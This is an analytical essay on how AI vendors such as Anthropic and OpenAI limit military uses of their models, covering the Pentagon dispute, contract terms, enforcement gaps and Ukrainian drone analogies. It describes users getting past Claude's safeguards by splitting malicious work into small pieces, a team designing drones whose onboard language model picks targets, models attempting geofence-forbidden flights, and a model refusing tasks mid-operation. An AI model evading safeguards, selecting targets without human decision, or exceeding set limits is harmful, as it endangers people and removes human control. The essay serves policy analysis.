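Anthropic's best rules on human control are for civilian hardware. They apply when a model's output moves a drone, vehicle or robot through a place where people may be present and no human approves the output first. The haulage dispatcher who wants a drone to follow a white lorry would have to meet these conditions, according to Anthropic:

- A qualified person can watch the drone and stop it at any time.
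- The drone stops or holds a safe state if that person intervenes, or if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.
- The drone or a separate controller enforces limits such as speed and operating area, whatever the model's output.

The last condition requires something very like a validator. The rules do not apply if a qualified person reviews the plan before the drone flies it, which is a weakness because people approve many bad plans. The rules also do not cover armed drones, because the policy bans them outright. A tailored government contract that allows armed drones could include the same conditions, but the published policy does not require it to, so an armed drone may have looser rules than a drone that follows lorries.

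### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* reports the company's account that it was the first leading AI company to put models on classified US government networks, and that defence and intelligence agencies used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The company also said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

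Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon prohibited two uses of its model, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused in his February statement, arguing that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He allowed that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

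The next day, 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to bar its contractors, and the firms that work with them, from doing any business with the company, Bloomberg reported. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep compromised products out of military systems. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C.

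Anthropic won the California case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The retaliation was for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's negotiating position, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* explains. Lin's order did not oblige anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon may still decide that Anthropic's restrictions make Claude the wrong model for military use, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but it may not tell contractors to give up unrelated business with the company.

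Anthropic lost the Washington case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation already under way overseas. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more AI regulation.

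The judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, but both rulings can stand because the cases concerned different legal powers. The California case covered the wider campaign against the company, including a designation under a defence procurement statute that ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) identifies, while the Washington case covered the 2018 law. Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its information systems, including those contractors run for it, but not punish the company more broadly. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Neither ruling settles whether a language model is reliable enough to direct a weapon, which was Amodei's stated reason for refusing.

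### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The company claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's.

The contract is less strict than the red line. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces the main clauses. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but may not use it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, a condition that the red line does not include.

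The condition matters because the department writes its own policy. Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or define the "appropriate" human judgement it requires. It is therefore hard to name anything the clause would forbid that the department had not already forbidden itself. If the department loosened the directive, the clause might loosen too. OpenAI later restated the restriction without the condition, and said that its principles also cover its existing work with the department. That promise is useful, but OpenAI can change its principles.

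OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have security-cleared employees involved. Keeping the models in the cloud makes it hard to use one on a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still interpret an order before takeoff. The officer who gives the order could also argue that the model did not "independently" direct anything.

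The translation step therefore fits within OpenAI's agreement on almost any reading. It probably also fitted within Anthropic's red lines, because the company had offered to do that job in the swarm contest. The companies differed much more over who decides disputed uses than over whether a model may interpret a commander's orders.

### Who should decide what a model may do in war?

A supplier has good reasons to refuse a use it thinks unsafe. Its engineers often know better than the customer where the product fails. If its tests show that a model guesses when an order is vague, and it sells the model to people who will give armed drones vague orders, it shares the blame for what follows. Legality is a poor excuse, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons, so the law currently rules out little. After a refusal, the government can still buy from a competitor, as the Pentagon did within hours,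 or build its own model. If it punishes companies for refusing, the people who know a product's faults will learn to keep quiet about them, and commanders will be worse informed.

The first argument for the government is accountability. Voters can remove a government that uses force badly, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but the public does not elect Anthropic's directors. A supplier also knows little about the situation, and may refuse to help with a drone strike without knowing that the alternative is to shell the same village with artillery. Only a few companies make the best models, so if they all attached conditions, they would together set part of a country's defence policy. OpenAI argues on similar grounds that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. The danger is greatest once forces depend on a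 product. If a model refused a task in the middle of an operation, soldiers would have no time to appeal and could die. The majority in Washington gave weight to this point and concluded that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks.

Much of the conflict between supplier and government disappears if the sale and the operation are considered separately. The supplier's case is stronger before a sale, when the government loses only one of several possible products, but the government's is stronger during an operation, partly because of the demand for meaningful human control. If drones hold back because of a restriction their officer didn't know about, the officer has lost some control over them, even if the restriction was well meant.

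If a vendor wants a limit on force to hold, it should write the limit into the contract, tell the officers about it and have ordinary software enforce it. Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and someone might argue that a model should too. Reliable refusal would be valuable, but in DroneServer's trials, models attempted more than half of the flights that the geofence prohibited.

The government's case also has a weakness, because the department writes many of the rules meant to restrain it. An administration can change what is permitted by revising its own directive on autonomous weapons, without asking voters or Congress. A law that defined the necessary human judgement, like the one in the Senate's draft defence bill, would answer this objection better than any vendor's policy could.

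### Where enforcement stops

A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can read what customers send, within the limits of its privacy terms. Anthropic's automated safeguards block some outputs as the model produces them, and its team monitors accounts and can warn, slow down, suspend or ban a customer. OpenAI also monitors use and may withdraw access, and customers can appeal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how a vendor enforces its acceptable-use policy against weapons work. It describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In each of the four cases that involved developing weapons, the company says it shut down the operation by banning every account it could link to the users.

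In the case closest to a model interpreting orders, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on board each drone would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base, and the design let it select targets, including people, without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of its code onto circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any such drone flew in combat. The case shows that some developers already want language models to take part in the decision to fire, beyond translating orders.

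The case also shows how hard misuse is to detect. The team hid its location by routing traffic through rented servers, and it used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The team started the project in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity it stopped by August, so the team may have worked for anywhere from days to about three months before being stopped. Other weapons developers split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. In a case involving hacking tools, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller pieces.

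A ban also cannot undo finished work. The developers in Yemen had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude. In a surveillance case in Mali, the customer ran the finished system on its own computers with a local model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its bans did not affect the system. A ban would not have disabled the Russian drones either, since their onboard model was not Claude and would not have needed an Anthropic account.

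#### Integrators

Many armed forces will get a model through another company, which leaves the vendor less able to see how the model is used. Under the terms for using Claude through Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic received data about how much a customer used the model but not the content. The customer had to use "reasonable efforts" to make its own users follow the policy. A vendor with only this data might notice that a drone company had sent ten thousand requests without knowing that they were orders to attack.

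Platforms that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval, but a firm that builds a model into a feature of its own product does not need this approval. A drone control program with a voice button seems to fall into the second group. The firm would still need permission for a national security use, so the policy relies on the firm to ask.

#### Classified networks

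On a classified network, the government decides who can see the orders. A vendor may have cleared employees there, as OpenAI says it does, or may see nothing, as with Google's Gemini. Even cleared employees would probably see only part of an operation, and a request to convert a sentence into coordinates looks much the same whether the drones are taking photographs or carrying explosives.

OpenAI proposes that government officials with the right authority, expertise and access should oversee high-risk uses, with extra tools such as audit logs where the risk warrants them. This is sensible, because inspectors and legislative committees can demand records that a supplier cannot. But under this arrangement public officials enforce the limits, and the policy's role is to require that they have the means to do so.

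#### Downloaded weights

The developer of an open-weight model has no user account to ban. It can sue for breach of the licence, but that is of little use against a foreign army. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military use. Meta said its policy prohibited this, but the company had no way to stop them.

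OpenAI's own open-weight models show the same gap. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence and, in a one-paragraph usage policy, asked users to obey the law. OpenAI promised that the swarm contest bids would comply with its usage policy, but if the bids used gpt-oss under its standard terms, the ban on weapons for OpenAI's hosted services did not obviously apply to them. OpenAI would have needed a separate agreement with its partners to impose that ban.

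Users give up some quality by choosing an open-weight model, but not enough to rule out military work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, but often reached a level the researchers found concerning. Interpreting a short order is probably easier than most of those tasks. One company's strict policy will therefore mostly affect customers who specifically want its model or care about following its terms.

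### Two suppliers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows what can happen when a civilian supplier objects to military use of its product. In April 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine, saying it did not want anyone to use its products to cause harm. Soldiers, volunteers and dealers on both sides kept buying the drones in other countries. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said his country was buying about 60% of the world's supply of DJI's Mavic drones.

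DJI's decision changed how the drones reached the front and probably raised their price, but it didn't keep them out of the war. DJI had little control over a drone after selling it, and Russian volunteers wrote replacement software that removed the company's built-in limits. A developer has similarly little control over a language model once someone has downloaded it, and copying a model, unlike a drone, costs almost nothing.

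SpaceX had more power because Starlink, its satellite internet service, works only while the company keeps it running. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that SpaceX had never intended Starlink as a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones. Ukrainian forces still kept using it on naval drones and large bombers. Later that year the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which moved some decisions from the company to a government.

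SpaceX's later action against Russian users was much more effective. By early 2026 Russian forces were fitting smuggled Starlink terminals to attack drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government then introduced a register of approved terminals and cut off the others, and Russian units lost a connection they relied on. This is the best evidence that a supplier can enforce a restriction in wartime. SpaceX could do so because it ran a live service that it could switch off, and because the Ukrainian government could tell it which terminals belonged to Ukrainian troops.

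The same power worries governments. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right about the risk, a businessman had decided whether an ally's attack could go ahead. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid this situation with language models.

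A model vendor would find it harder than SpaceX did to use such power precisely. SpaceX could act on a terminal's registration, position and speed. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to work out from a sentence such as "Find the white lorry on the north road and follow it" whether the customer is a haulage firm or an artillery unit.
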